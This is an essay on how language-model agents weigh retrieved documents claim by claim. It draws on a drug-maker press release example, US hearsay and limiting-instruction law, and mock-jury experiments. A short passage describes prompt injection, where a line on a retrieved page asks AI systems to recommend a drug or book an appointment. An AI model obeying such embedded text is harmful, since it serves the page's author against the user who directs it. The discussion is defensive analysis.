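# Claim-specific authority of retrieved documents in language model agents

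## What it means to trust a source for some claims only

Claim-specific authority is the weight that a source deserves on one kind of claim, which may differ from the weight it deserves on another. A tax office is an excellent source on filing deadlines but an ordinary one on whether a tax is fair. People make such distinctions all the time, usually without noticing. Language models now have to make them too, because they answer questions and carry out tasks using documents they look up, and those documents come from parties with very different knowledge and interests. Whether models can trust a source for some kinds of claim and not for others is an open question, and the relevant work is scattered across law, psychology, library science and machine learning.

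### From query to answer

These systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents fetched when the question arrives. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the process from start to finish. Before any question arrives, a program splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. When a question comes in, the system may first reword it into a better search query. A retriever then finds passages that match the query, either by shared words or by closeness between numerical representations of meaning. The system adds the best matches to the model's input along with the question, and the model then writes its answer.

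The designer of a fixed pipeline sets the order of these steps in advance, but in an agent the model decides as it runs whether to search, what to search for and how often. *SoK* (2026), another survey, treats this as a sequence of decisions that draws on reasoning, retrieval, memory and tools. A misjudged document can do more harm in an agent than in a pipeline because it can influence the next search, and the agent may finish by placing an order or sending an email.

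Nothing in this sequence indicates which claims a passage can be trusted on. The retriever ranks passages by how well they match the query, and the clues a human reader would use can be lost. Tang and colleagues note that splitting text at fixed lengths cuts content off mid-thought, so the words "press release" at the top of a page can easily end up in a different passage from the sentence that matters. Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that evidence of a source's stake may be on the page, or in public ownership records, but absent from the excerpt the model receives.

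### A press release and a patient

Suppose a doctor asks an agent whether a patient with arthritis should switch from her current medicine to a newer one. The best match in the agent's search is a press release from the newer drug's maker, dated 3 March. It reports that the drug outperformed the patient's current medicine in a trial of 600 people, and says patients should switch without delay.

The release is almost conclusive evidence that the company announced this result in these words on 3 March. If the page is genuine, it is the announcement itself, and later findings about the drug cannot change what the company announced.

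The release is weak evidence about whether the drug beats its rival. The company probably knows the trial data better than anyone else, but it also chose which parts to publish. Kuriya, Schneid and Bell (2008), in *Quality of Pharmaceutical Industry Press Releases Based on Original Research*, examined 235 research announcements that ten leading drug companies issued in 2005. Of these, 81% reported the size of the study and 76% mentioned harms, but only 6% noted any limitation of the research, and 29% put no figures on the results. When figures did appear, they were ratios 73% of the time. A ratio can make a small benefit look large (a fall from two cases in a thousand to one in a thousand "halves the risk"). More than half of the releases reported conference presentations, and nearly half of those presentations were still unpublished at least 20 months later. Kuriya and colleagues did not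 check whether the stated facts were accurate, so their figures are evidence of selective reporting but provide little evidence about outright falsehood.

Companies disclose more selectively when the news is bad. In July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited a 2015 analysis by its own researchers, which found that companies announcing a failed application had left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. When the agency had asked for a new trial, companies did not mention it roughly 40% of the time. BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reports that 21% of the companies' press releases contained nothing that matched the agency's letter, and that companies issued no release for 18% of the letters. An agent should therefore infer little from what a release omits.

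The release has no authority to tell the agent what to do, because the agent works for the doctor, who asked the question. "Patients should switch without delay" is good evidence only that the company wants patients to switch. The same would be true of a line on the page asking AI systems to recommend the drug or book an appointment. Such lines are a practical danger. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) briefly reviews research showing that instructions hidden in retrieved material can change how models behave.

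### Relevance, support, reliability, authority

The release is highly relevant to the doctor's question because it names both medicines and compares them. A retriever selects documents for relevance, which is easy to mistake for credibility. According to Rieh's (2009) encyclopedia entry, *Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information*, library science itself long treated credibility as one criterion for judging relevance, and only later studied it as a subject in its own right.

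A document supports a claim when the claim follows from what the document says, whether or not the document is right. If the agent writes that the newer drug outperformed the older one and cites the release, the citation is correct and would pass benchmarks built to check support, but the doctor may still be badly informed. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) makes this point about public information services, which need trustworthy sources even when their citations are perfect.

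General reliability is how often a source is right across everything it publishes. A large drug maker could do rather well on this measure, because most sentences in a press release concern names, dates, trial sites and numbers of patients, and most of them are probably true. An average over all those sentences is little help in judging the one the doctor cares about. The agent needs to assess the release's authority on claims of comparative benefit, where the company has the most to gain from a favourable reading.

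These properties do not always occur together in practice. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) scored 761,495 citations from ten search-equipped models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three separate tests. The answer did not reflect the cited page in 30.6% of cases, the type of publisher did not suit the subject in 27.1%, and the page's purpose did not fit the question in 5.1%. All three tests failed for 0.42% of citations, which is the share expected if the failures were unrelated. GPT-5 picked suitable sources but often misreported them, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reported its sources faithfully but more often picked unsuitable ones. Company pages made up 21% of all the citations, so it is common for an agent to rely on a manufacturer's account.

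### Wilson's spheres

Patrick Wilson, a librarian and philosopher at Berkeley, worked out much of this for human readers in *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983). People learn most things from others, and Wilson used the term cognitive authority for the influence on one's thinking that one would recognise as proper. He wrote that this authority comes in degrees and belongs to a sphere, and that "on questions outside it, one may speak with no authority at all" (quoted in Blechinger's *Cognitive Authority, Expertise, and the Conspiracist Mindset*, 2023). Rieh also cites the philosopher Richard De George, who describes authority as a relation among a bearer, a subject and a field, meaning that one person has authority for another person about something.

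Actual readers seem to trust sources for some claims only. Savolainen (2007), in *Media credibility and cognitive authority*, interviewed twenty Finnish environmental activists, and nine of them could not name a most credible medium. Those nine usually said that it depended mainly on the topic.

However, Wilson's spheres are too coarse for the press release, which concerns a single subject, the drug, but is more credible on some points than on others. Wilson's division of credibility into competence and trustworthiness suggests why. The company's competence hardly varies from one sentence to the next, but its trustworthiness does, because it has more to gain from readers believing some claims than others. If the release admits that the drug caused liver damage in some patients, that admission deserves more weight than the claim of superiority two lines above it, although the same people wrote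 both about the same trial.

Wilson also described a kind of authority in which people trust a source even about which topics it has authority on. Blechinger uses this idea to explain how followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory came to accept an anonymous source on any topic. A retrieved document may contain a smaller claim to the same kind of authority, such as a statement that it is definitive guidance for prescribers. The agent has to judge the document's scope on grounds other than that statement.

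### Authority as a function

To put the argument so far in notation, let *A*(*s*, *c*, *u*) be the authority of source *s* on claims of type *c* when the agent puts the statement to use *u*. The use matters because an agent can treat a statement as evidence of different things. In a truth use, the agent treats the statement as evidence that it is true. In a non-truth use, the agent treats it only as evidence of something else, such as that someone made the statement or that its readers were warned.

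| Statement in the release | Type of claim | Use | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug outperformed the older medicine | Comparative benefit | Truth use: it did | Low |
| The drug outperformed the older medicine | Comparative benefit | Non-truth use: the company said so on 3 March | Very high |
| The trial enrolled 600 people | Trial detail | Truth use: it did | Fairly high |
| Patients should switch without delay | Advice | Instruction to the agent | None |

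For the evidential uses, *A* can be defined as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the statement if the agent's conclusion is true divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company would announce superiority 90% of the time if its drug were better and 30% of the time if it were not, because of a lucky trial or a favorable choice of measure. The ratio is 3, so an agent that began at even odds should become 75% confident that the drug is better. For the conclusion that the company made the announcement, the ratio might be 300, since only a forged or misdated page could mislead, and an agent that began at even odds should become 99.7% confident. An instruction has no such ratio, because whether to obey it depends on who has the right to direct the agent. Rieh makes this distinction by separating cognitive authority from administrative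 authority, since expertise on a subject does not give someone the power to command.

A global reliability score, which rates a source once for everything it says, is the special case in which *A*(*s*, *c*, *u*) = *R*(*s*) for every *c* and *u*. No single value of *R*(*s*) works in the example. At 3, the agent doubts that the company made a statement it plainly made, and at 300, the agent relies on the word of the company selling the drug and is almost certain that the drug is better.

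Giving a source one score for all its claims is nevertheless common. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) cites Wilson but gives each of 10,000 web domains a single score from PageRank, a measure of how many important pages link to a site. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 132 news sites one reliability number and applies it to every question. A single score is easy to produce and can help. In tests with five Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, *AuthorityBench* found that selecting documents by authority improved answers to yes-or-no questions on topics such as medicine and current affairs. The bigger obstacle to scoring sources by type of claim is a lack of data. A source may have a track record of thousands of statements, but sorting them into narrow types may leave only three or four in each, too few for a useful estimate.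 If the types are narrow enough, every claim is its own type and has no record at all. The formula does not settle how coarse the types should be.

Some systems keep part of the function. Seo and colleagues rate each type of publisher separately on ten subjects, so a forum gets the top rating for programming and the bottom one for medicine. This restores a rough version of *c* but leaves out *u*. Zhou and colleagues score each pairing of a page with a query and refuse to label publishers. Their score is the geometric mean of four ratings (the source's stake, its advocacy, how far it hides the relationship, and how independent it looks), so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. They warn that a low score does not certify a page as safe. For example, a press release that openly identifies itself hides nothing and would score zero, but it is still only weak evidence that the drug is better.

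### What a model would have to do

To use the press release well, the agent first has to recognise what kind of claim it is reading. This can be hard because different kinds of claim may differ by only a few words. "The drug outperformed its rival" and "the company reports that the drug outperformed its rival" need different evidence, and a model condensing ten documents into one paragraph may well drop the attribution.

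The agent then has to give each claim the right weight. An agent that believes everything from a drug company gets this wrong, but so does one that distrusts everything, because it would reject the date of the announcement and the admission about liver damage along with the sales pitch.

Finally, the agent has to keep the document from influencing conclusions that the document should not support. An agent might correctly label the superiority claim as the company's own, give it little weight when asked about it directly, and still favor switching somewhat more than if it had never read the release. An item's residual influence is the effect it still has on conclusions it was not allowed to support. Courts face the same risk when they admit evidence for one purpose but not another.

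In principle, one can measure the effect by running the agent many times with the release in its input and many times without it, then comparing how often it recommends the switch. In the runs with the release, the agent is instructed to use it only as a record of what the company announced. However, permitted uses of the release can also change how often the agent recommends the switch. An agent that learns from the release that a trial exists may find the published results, and if those results are good, it should recommend the drug more often.

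## A witness's earlier statement: evidence admitted for one purpose only

Two cars collide at a crossroads, and one driver sues the other for running a red light. At trial, a bystander testifies that the light was green when the defendant drove through. The plaintiff's lawyer then calls a friend of the bystander, who says that on the evening of the crash she told him it was red. US courts have traditionally let jurors use her earlier remark to doubt her testimony, but not to decide what colour the light was.

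Federal trials follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975 and many states have copied. Rule 801(c), as printed in *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, defines hearsay as a statement that the speaker did not make while testifying at the current trial and that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted in the statement". Judges exclude hearsay unless an exception covers it, mainly because the other side had no chance to question the speaker in front of the jury. Because the definition depends partly on what a party uses the statement to prove, the same remark can be hearsay in one argument and not in another.

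### Doubting the witness and proving the light

The plaintiff's lawyer might draw either of two conclusions from the remark. The first is that jurors should rely on the bystander less because she has given two incompatible accounts. Lawyers call this impeachment, and it works whichever account is wrong. The second is that the light was red. This follows only if what she told her friend was true, so the remark is hearsay when used for this purpose. Until 2026, the federal rules allowed lawyers to use an inconsistent statement as proof of its content only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury, at a formal proceeding or in a deposition, and a chat with a friend did not qualify.

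The difference can decide the case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a juror would think red and green equally likely without the bystander's testimony, and that her testimony is four times as likely if the light was green as if it was red. A juror who believes her is then 80% confident of green. If the friend's evidence completely destroys her credibility, her testimony becomes equally likely either way, and the juror returns to 50%. Impeachment alone can't raise confidence in red above 50%, because it only removes her testimony as evidence for green. But if the juror also treats the remark as evidence about the light, and thinks it three times as likely if the light was red, confidence in red rises to 75%. A civil plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, so this plaintiff loses at 50% and wins at 75%.

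The same reasoning gives a rough check on a language model. If a document is in the model's input only to cast doubt on another document, it should at most return the model's answer to what it would have been with neither. The check is rough because a lie can itself be informative. A juror who learned that the defendant had paid the bystander to say green could reasonably suspect that the truth was bad for the defendant.

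### Keeping evidence to its proper scope

Rule 105 covers evidence that is admissible for one purpose but not another, or against one party but not another. If a party asks in time, the judge must restrict the evidence to its proper scope and instruct the jury accordingly. In *Evidence for Limited Purpose*, the Ninth Circuit's model instruction for federal judges in the western states, the judge names the evidence and its permitted purpose, then tells jurors to consider it "only for that limited purpose and not for any other purpose". The commentary recommends such an instruction whenever evidence is admitted for a limited purpose. It also quotes the court's view that careful and frequent instructions can reduce or eliminate prejudice when several defendants are tried together.

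A court usually limits evidence to one purpose only if a party asks. Without a request, the jury may consider the evidence for all purposes, according to the Massachusetts Court System's *Guide to Evidence Section 105* (2025), whose rule has nearly the same wording as the federal one. The party must ask when the evidence is introduced, and is no longer entitled to a limit after the close of evidence. But Massachusetts requires a limiting instruction where there is a risk of improper use, and the Ninth Circuit requires one even without a request where omitting it would affect a defendant's substantial rights. Otherwise, the limit depends on an opponent who notices the danger and objects. An agent reading a retrieved page has no such opponent, so any limit on how it uses the page has to come from the system's designer, the user or the model itself.

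Limits of this sort are common in evidence law. The law professor Sherry Colb points out in *Multi-Relevant Evidence in Criminal Cases* that most rules that seem to exclude evidence prohibit inferences instead. A party may not use someone's liability insurance to show that the person was negligent, but may be able to use it to show something else, such as who controlled the car. A defendant's old larceny conviction may count against his credibility as a witness, but not as proof that he committed the robbery now charged. In a Massachusetts murder case, prosecutors could show the jury a gun that could not have fired the fatal shots, because it suggested that the defendant was familiar with firearms. The jury was not to conclude from it that he was the kind of person who shoots people.

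### Statements that matter even if they are false

Courts also admit statements as evidence of notice, a use that, like impeachment, doesn't depend on the statement being true. If a customer tells a shop manager that there is oil on the floor, and someone slips there ten minutes later, the customer's words are evidence that the manager had been warned. The injured person still has to prove by other means that there was oil on the floor. Similarly, if an employee replied to a complaint on a manufacturer's support forum, the retrieved complaint is good evidence that the company had heard about a fault by the date of the reply, even though the customer may have misdiagnosed it.

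Courts also admit words for their effect on the person who heard them. In *Subramaniam v. Public Prosecutor* (1956), a man stood trial in British-ruled Malaya for possessing ammunition, then a capital offence. His defence was that guerrillas had captured him and threatened his life. The trial judge refused to let him repeat what they had said, ruling that it was hearsay. The Privy Council in London quashed the conviction. The threats mattered because they could have made him fear for his life, whether or not the guerrillas meant them.

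Some words have legal force of their own. "I accept your offer" can complete a contract, and "I am giving you this ring" can turn handing over a ring into a gift. Saying the words is itself the legal event, so the speaker's honesty hardly matters. This category is probably the most useful one for an agent. A signed lease or a notice of cancellation has great authority on the parties' obligations because it helps to create them, and even a landlord with a long record of lying can write a binding lease. The same lease may have very little authority for its claim that the flat is in excellent condition.

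### An accusation too loud to ignore

In each of these examples, the words support a conclusion that does not require them to be true, but the people who hear them may also draw conclusions that do. In *Shepard v. United States* (1933), a jury had convicted an army doctor of poisoning his wife. While ill in bed, she had asked her nurse to fetch a bottle of whisky from which she had drunk just before collapsing. She asked whether enough was left to test for poison, and then said, "Dr. Shepard has poisoned me."

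The trial judge admitted the accusation as a dying declaration, an exception to the hearsay rule for statements by people who believe they are about to die. The Supreme Court found no adequate evidence that the wife had lost hope when she spoke, more than three weeks before she died. The government then argued that, because the defence had suggested suicide, her words were admissible as evidence that she wanted to live.

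This argument has some merit, since a woman who wants her drink tested for poison does not sound suicidal, whether or not she is right about her husband. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the Court, rejected it. Prosecutors had offered her words at trial as proof of who poisoned her, and could not claim on appeal that the words had been admitted only to show her will to live. Cardozo also thought that for jurors to take the accusation as a sign of her will to live, while ignoring whom it accused, was "a feat beyond the compass of ordinary minds".

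Thirty-five years later the Court reached a similar conclusion about a limit that a judge had actually imposed. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), Bruton and Evans stood trial together for armed robbery. Evans had told a postal inspector that he and Bruton committed the robbery. Evans did not testify, so Bruton's lawyer could not question him. The judge told the jury to use the confession against Evans and to disregard it when considering Bruton.

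This was an odder request than the one in the traffic case. The jurors could use the statement "Bruton and I did it" as evidence against the defendant who confessed, but had to ignore it when deciding whether Bruton was guilty. The Court held that the risk of jurors failing to do this was too great, given the stakes for the defendant, and that the instruction was not an adequate substitute for cross-examination. It quoted an earlier opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who had called the idea that such instructions work an "unmitigated fiction". Justice Byron White dissented. He thought jurors could disregard a co-defendant's confession, partly because it is much weaker evidence than a defendant's own and comes from someone with an obvious reason to shift the blame.

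Since *Bruton*, the Court has continued to rely on limiting instructions while trying to work out when they are too weak. In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), it accepted an instruction as sufficient where prosecutors had edited a confession to remove every reference to the other defendant, even though later testimony connected her to it. In *Gray v. Maryland* (1998), it refused to rely on an instruction where prosecutors had replaced the name with a blank and the word "deleted", which practically invited jurors to look across the courtroom and fill in the name. In *Samia v. United States* (2023), it accepted an instruction where the confession referred to "the other person". The outcomes depend a good deal on how directly the confession accuses the other defendant, but jurors may not find "the other person" much harder to decode than a blank.

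### The analyst who had left the laboratory

The problem in *Shepard* and *Bruton* was how jurors would use a statement. *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) raised a more basic problem, because the use the state called permissible was actually the forbidden one.

Police in Arizona had seized suspected drugs from Jason Smith. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at the state's crime laboratory, tested the material and recorded her methods and results. By the time of the trial, she no longer worked there. Prosecutors called another analyst, Greggory Longoni, who had not taken part in the testing. He read Rast's notes and report, described to the jury what she had done, and gave what he called his independent opinion that the items were methamphetamine, marijuana and cannabis.

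Arizona relied on a principle in Rule 703 and its state counterparts that an expert may base an opinion on inadmissible facts if experts in the field would reasonably rely on them. For instance, a doctor can rely on a colleague's notes. Under the federal version, the party calling the expert may reveal inadmissible facts to the jury only if their value in helping jurors evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs their prejudicial effect. Arizona's courts reasoned that Rast's statements were admitted only to explain the basis of Longoni's opinion, so the state had not offered them for their truth. The courts concluded that Smith therefore had no constitutional right to question Rast about them.

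Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, reasoned that Rast's notes could support Longoni's conclusion only if Rast had carried out the tests she described and obtained the results she recorded. The Court held that when an expert supports an opinion by repeating an absent person's statement, and the statement supports the opinion only if it is true, the prosecution has offered it for its truth. It sent the case back to Arizona to decide the separate question of whether Rast's records were the kind of formal statement, made for use at trial, that the Constitution's confrontation clause covers.

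Although the holding is about experts in criminal trials, the reasoning gives a general test for a disguised truth use. Take the conclusion that somebody wants to draw and suppose that the statement is false. If the fact that someone made the statement no longer does anything to support the conclusion, then the use was a truth use, whatever name it went by. In symbols, let *m* be the event that the statement was made, *t* the proposition that it is true, and *C* the conclusion. The use is independent of truth when

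*P*(*C* | *m*, not *t*) > *P*(*C* | not *t*),

that is, when the making of the statement raises the probability of the conclusion even on the assumption that the statement is wrong.

Even if the floor was dry, the customer's warning makes it more likely that the shop manager had heard a complaint. Rast's notes, however, are no evidence that the powder was methamphetamine if the positive test they record never took place. Kagan contrasted the notes with the evidence in *Tennessee v. Street* (1985). Street claimed that a sheriff had made him repeat an accomplice's confession, so prosecutors read the accomplice's confession to the jury to show how much it differed from Street's. The two confessions differed whether or not the accomplice had told the truth.

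The test is useful for retrieved documents because systems can relabel evidence without changing how they use it. Suppose an agent files a drug company's press release under "background" and then recommends the drug because the background is encouraging. If the trial result in the release is false, the recommendation loses its support, so the agent has relied on the release for its truth. A model that summarises a document "for context only" and then reasons from the summary relies on the document in the same way. Using the release only to find the published trial depends on the trial's name being right, but not on the reported result.

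Kagan's opinion also allows experts to use work they have not done themselves by answering a hypothetical question about what would follow if certain test results were accurate. The prosecution must then prove the results some other way. An agent can write a similar conditional sentence, such as "if the company's account of the trial is complete, the newer drug is better". But a summary can omit the condition as easily as it can omit an attribution, and an agent that books the appointment is acting as though the condition were met.

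Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that Longoni had gone too far, since he had presented Rast's statements as true. But they objected to the Court's broader reasoning. Alito thought Rule 703 had sensibly allowed experts to explain their opinions while judges told jurors not to take the underlying facts as proven, and he noted that the law generally presumes jurors follow instructions. The disagreement is partly about jurors' abilities and partly about logic. Kagan seems right about the logic, because a juror who suspended judgement about whether Rast's results were true would have no reason to accept Longoni's opinion.

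A use can pass the test and still be unsafe. The wife's accusation in *Shepard* passes, since her request to have the whisky tested suggests that she wanted to live even if her husband was innocent. The test also doesn't show whether the permitted conclusion matters. Police officers sometimes testify that an informant named the defendant, supposedly just to explain why they went to his house. The explanation holds even if the informant was lying, but if nobody disputes why the police went there, the tip can only serve to suggest that the defendant is guilty. So a judge, or a designer, also has to ask whether the case needs the innocent use.

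### The 2026 amendment

A recent amendment changes how federal courts may use the remark about the red light. The drafters of the original rules wanted to admit every inconsistent statement by a testifying witness as proof of what it said, but Congress limited this to statements made under penalty of perjury at formal proceedings. On 8 April 2026 the Supreme Court ordered an amendment to Rule 801(d)(1)(A) that removes the restriction. The text that Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent to Congress requires only that the witness testifies, is open to cross-examination about the earlier statement, and said something inconsistent with the testimony. Under the amendment, the bystander's remark to her friend can help to prove that the light was red.

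The order set 1 December 2026 as the effective date, for cases begun after that and, as far as is just and practicable, for those already under way. Under the statute reprinted in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), an amendment that the Court transmits by 1 May can take effect on 1 December of the same year without a vote in Congress, unless a law provides otherwise. The change therefore took effect on schedule unless Congress legislated to stop it. Congress does occasionally intervene, and in 1979 it delayed an amendment to another rule by thirteen months.

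The rule was changed partly because judges and lawyers were frustrated with the limiting instruction. Judge Patrick Schiltz (2024), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, wrote for the judiciary's drafting committee that judges had to give the instruction in virtually all trials and that lay jurors struggled to follow it because it was hard to understand. His successor as chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2025), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, called removing the instruction a major advantage. The amendment also matches a 2014 change for earlier statements consistent with a witness's testimony. By the committee's count, 22 state jurisdictions already had broader rules than the federal one.

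The committee's main justification, however, was cross-examination. Courts distrust hearsay because the speaker is absent, but the bystander is in the witness box, where the defendant's lawyer can ask her about the remark and jurors can watch her try to explain it. The committee granted that statements under oath are probably more reliable, but thought that later questioning under oath addressed this concern. It saw no reason for an unrecorded remark to be harder to prove than any other unrecorded fact. It also considered a witness's denial that she made the remark to be effective cross-examination in itself, because no admission could help the other side as much.

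Most of the eight public comments were favourable. Associations of federal magistrate judges, trial lawyers and criminal defence lawyers supported the change. Professor Colin Miller opposed it because a jury could convict a defendant solely on a statement that the witness no longer stands by. The committee stressed in response, in its explanatory note, that the rule governs whether a jury may hear a statement, not whether the statement is enough to win. This only partly answers the objection, because the amendment does not itself guarantee that a judge will stop such a case before it reaches the jury.

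The injury law firm Chris Corzo agreed that even the clearest instruction would not get most jurors to keep the two uses apart. It still opposed the amendment, arguing that some supposed earlier statements will be deepfakes. Another commenter, Michael Ravnitzky, liked the aim but wanted judges to consider whether a statement had been taken out of context. The committee discussed adding a sentence about context to its note but decided against it because it thought courts already deal with the problem.

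Doubts remained inside the committee too. The Justice Department abstained in 2024 and voted in favour in 2025, but called the matter a close call. Its representative said that delayed cross-examination is not equivalent to questioning someone at the time, and worried about witnesses who deny having spoken. The final vote was 8 to 1. One unpersuaded member predicted that defence lawyers would regret their support.

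The amendment does not justify letting language models use retrieved documents for every purpose. Part of the argument for it does apply to them, since a system that depends on a restriction its reader cannot follow is less safe than it seems. But the committee could drop the restriction because the witness was there to answer questions, and nobody can cross-examine a press release. An agent can look for the trial data behind the release, or for an independent review, and this may partly make up for the lack of cross-examination. If it finds neither, it is like a juror who has heard the friend's testimony but not the bystander's.

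### Keeping the item out

The amendment removes an unworkable limit by allowing the use it forbade. A judge may instead exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if its probative value is substantially outweighed by a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion of the issues or misleading the jury. Furman's committee expressly kept this power over the inconsistent statements that the amendment lets in.

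When evidence has both a permitted use and a forbidden one, the judge weighs its value for the permitted use against the harm it would do through the forbidden one. According to the drafters' note to Rule 403, judges should consider how well a limiting instruction is likely to work and whether the party has other means of proof. The rule allows exclusion only if the harm "substantially" outweighs the value, so the jury hears the evidence when the two are about equal. Rule 703 reverses this test for the inadmissible facts behind an expert's opinion, so those facts stay out when the two are about equal.

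Colb regards Rule 403 as a way for courts to acknowledge that instructions to jurors sometimes fail. She cites studies in which jurors had great difficulty confining evidence to its permitted purpose, and in which an instruction may even have drawn more attention to the forbidden one. Her example of evidence that should have been excluded is the expert testimony in *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a death penalty case. The defence called a psychologist who thought the defendant unlikely to be dangerous but also said that being black was statistically associated with future violence. No instruction could be relied on to make jurors consider the first opinion and disregard the second.

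When a court excludes evidence, the jury also loses its permitted use. A court can sometimes avoid this by substituting narrower evidence. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), prosecutors had to prove that a man charged with possessing a gun had an earlier felony conviction. He offered to admit that he had one, so that the jury would not learn that it was for a violent assault. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have accepted the offer, because the name of the crime added prejudice but almost no evidence of anything the prosecution was entitled to prove.

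Substitution works less well when the permitted use depends on details rather than a bare fact. Furman's committee criticised judges who tell jurors that a defendant has a felony conviction without naming the crime, when the purpose is to assess his honesty as a witness. Some felonies have more bearing on honesty than others, so jurors need to know the crime to decide how much weight to give the conviction.

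A retrieval system could do something similar with the press release by giving the model one line that records who announced a trial result and when. That line would be enough for a question about the company's announcements, but the model would have to read what the company wrote to answer whether it had overstated its findings.

In court, exclusion and substitution both depend on the judge examining an item that the jurors who decide the case may never see. A single model that reads a document, decides to disregard it and then answers the question has to act as both judge and juror. To get the protection that Rule 403 offers, a designer would need one component to read the document and another, which has not read it, to write the answer.

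## Experiments on whether jurors obey limiting instructions

Justices Cardozo and Jackson doubted that jurors could use evidence only for its permitted purpose, and so did the drafters of the 2026 amendment. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s with mock juries, in which volunteers read or hear an invented trial and give a verdict.

In the standard design, researchers randomly assign volunteers to three groups, which get the same trial except for one item, such as the defendant's criminal record. One group never hears the item, another hears it without restriction, and the third hears it with an instruction to disregard it or to use it for one purpose only. Let *v*₀, *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the conviction rates in these three groups. The item's effect without an instruction is *v*₁ − *v*₀. The instruction reduces this effect by *v*₁ − *v*₂, leaving a residual influence of *v*₂ − *v*₀.

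*Social Science Findings and the Jury's Ability to Disregard Evidence* (Eichhorn, 1989) describes an early experiment by the University of Chicago's jury project. Mock jurors set damages against a driver who was clearly liable for a collision. They awarded an average of $33,000 if they did not know the driver was insured, $37,000 if they did, and $46,000 if they were also told to disregard the insurance. Dale Broeder, who worked on the project, suspected that the fuss over the insurance had made it seem important. Recordings of the deliberations showed that the instruction did stop jurors from discussing insurance, so their conversation alone would have suggested that they were obeying it.

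### Disregarding an item altogether

Later results vary widely. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. On average, inadmissible evidence still moved verdicts in the direction it pointed after a judge had told jurors to ignore it. Steblay and colleagues described this effect as small but "quite robust", and found it whether the evidence helped the prosecution or the defence. Objecting to evidence also carried a risk, because jurors gave contested evidence extra weight when the judge ruled it admissible.

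Strong inadmissible evidence can still have a large effect on jurors who are told to disregard it. *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) reports a series of online experiments with 1,432 Americans. Most of them judged a man charged with stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe, on deliberately balanced evidence. The published odds imply that about 56% of participants found him guilty on the admissible evidence alone, and about 94% did when they also heard an illegal wiretap in which he admitted the theft. A plain instruction to disregard the wiretap lowered this to about 82%, removing slightly less than a third of the increase. An instruction that warned jurors how hard it is to disregard evidence and asked them to make an effort lowered it to about 75%. A 50-cent bonus for reaching the same verdict as most of the people who had never heard the wiretap also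 lowered it to about 75%.

These percentages are also approximate because Engel and colleagues recruited the groups in separate waves, so some of the differences may reflect who signed up. A recorded confession is also an extreme test, since a juror who wants to reach the right verdict has a strong reason to use it.

At the other extreme, an item may have no effect to remove. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) gave 624 people a case about a fatal shooting in a bar. Neither the inadmissible item, the defendant's old conviction, nor an instruction to disregard it changed the verdicts much. This result does not show that the instruction failed, because the conviction had little influence to remove, although Sandberg and colleagues count it as further evidence that instructions fail.

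| Experiment and item | Never heard it | Heard it | Heard it with a plain instruction to disregard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago project, recounted by Eichhorn: insurance | $33,000 | $37,000 | $46,000 |
| Engel and colleagues: confession on a wiretap | 56% guilty | 94% guilty | 82% guilty |
| Sandberg and colleagues: old conviction | 43.5% guilty | 44.7% guilty | 46.5% guilty |

### Giving jurors a reason

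Kassin and Sommers (1997) tested whether the reason for excluding evidence matters. Their mock jurors heard about a wiretap that the judge then ruled inadmissible. Some learned that the recording was unreliable, and others that the police had obtained it illegally. Sandberg and colleagues report that the second group convicted more often.

The meta-analysis found the same pattern. Instructions worked better when the judge explained that the evidence was unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant than when the judge gave no reason or said that the evidence was illegally obtained. In the experiments by Engel and colleagues, explaining that the wiretap violated the defendant's constitutional rights worked no better than giving no reason.

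This suggests that jurors often disobey because they want to reach the right verdict. An illegal recording can still be accurate, so ignoring it may mean acquitting a thief, whereas they can ignore an unreliable recording without that conflict. If so, human readers should find it easier to discount a press release as biased than to ignore a document they believe but are not allowed to use.

Explaining an instruction does not always make jurors more likely to follow it. Kerri Pickel (1995) found that mock jurors disregarded hearsay whether or not the judge explained the rule, but disregarded a previous conviction only when the judge gave no explanation. Perhaps the legal explanation did not persuade them that a criminal record is irrelevant.

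### Using an item for one purpose only

Jurors told to disregard an item must treat it as though they had never heard it, but under a limited-purpose instruction they can still use it for some conclusions. The agent with the press release is in a position more like the second.

Obedience to a limiting instruction is also harder to test because the permitted use of the evidence may properly change the outcome, as it may for the agent. Jurors who doubt a defendant's testimony because of his criminal record may convict him more often without breaking any rule.

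Wissler and Saks (1985), in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, varied the defendant's earlier crime. They approached 160 adults around Boston, in places such as laundromats and airports, and gave each a two-page summary of a car theft or murder trial. Some summaries did not mention a record. In others the defendant had a conviction for the same crime, for a different one (murder in the theft case, car theft in the murder case) or for perjury. The judge's instruction told jurors to use the record only to judge whether the defendant was believable. If they obeyed, a perjury conviction should have hurt him most, because perjury bears most directly on honesty.

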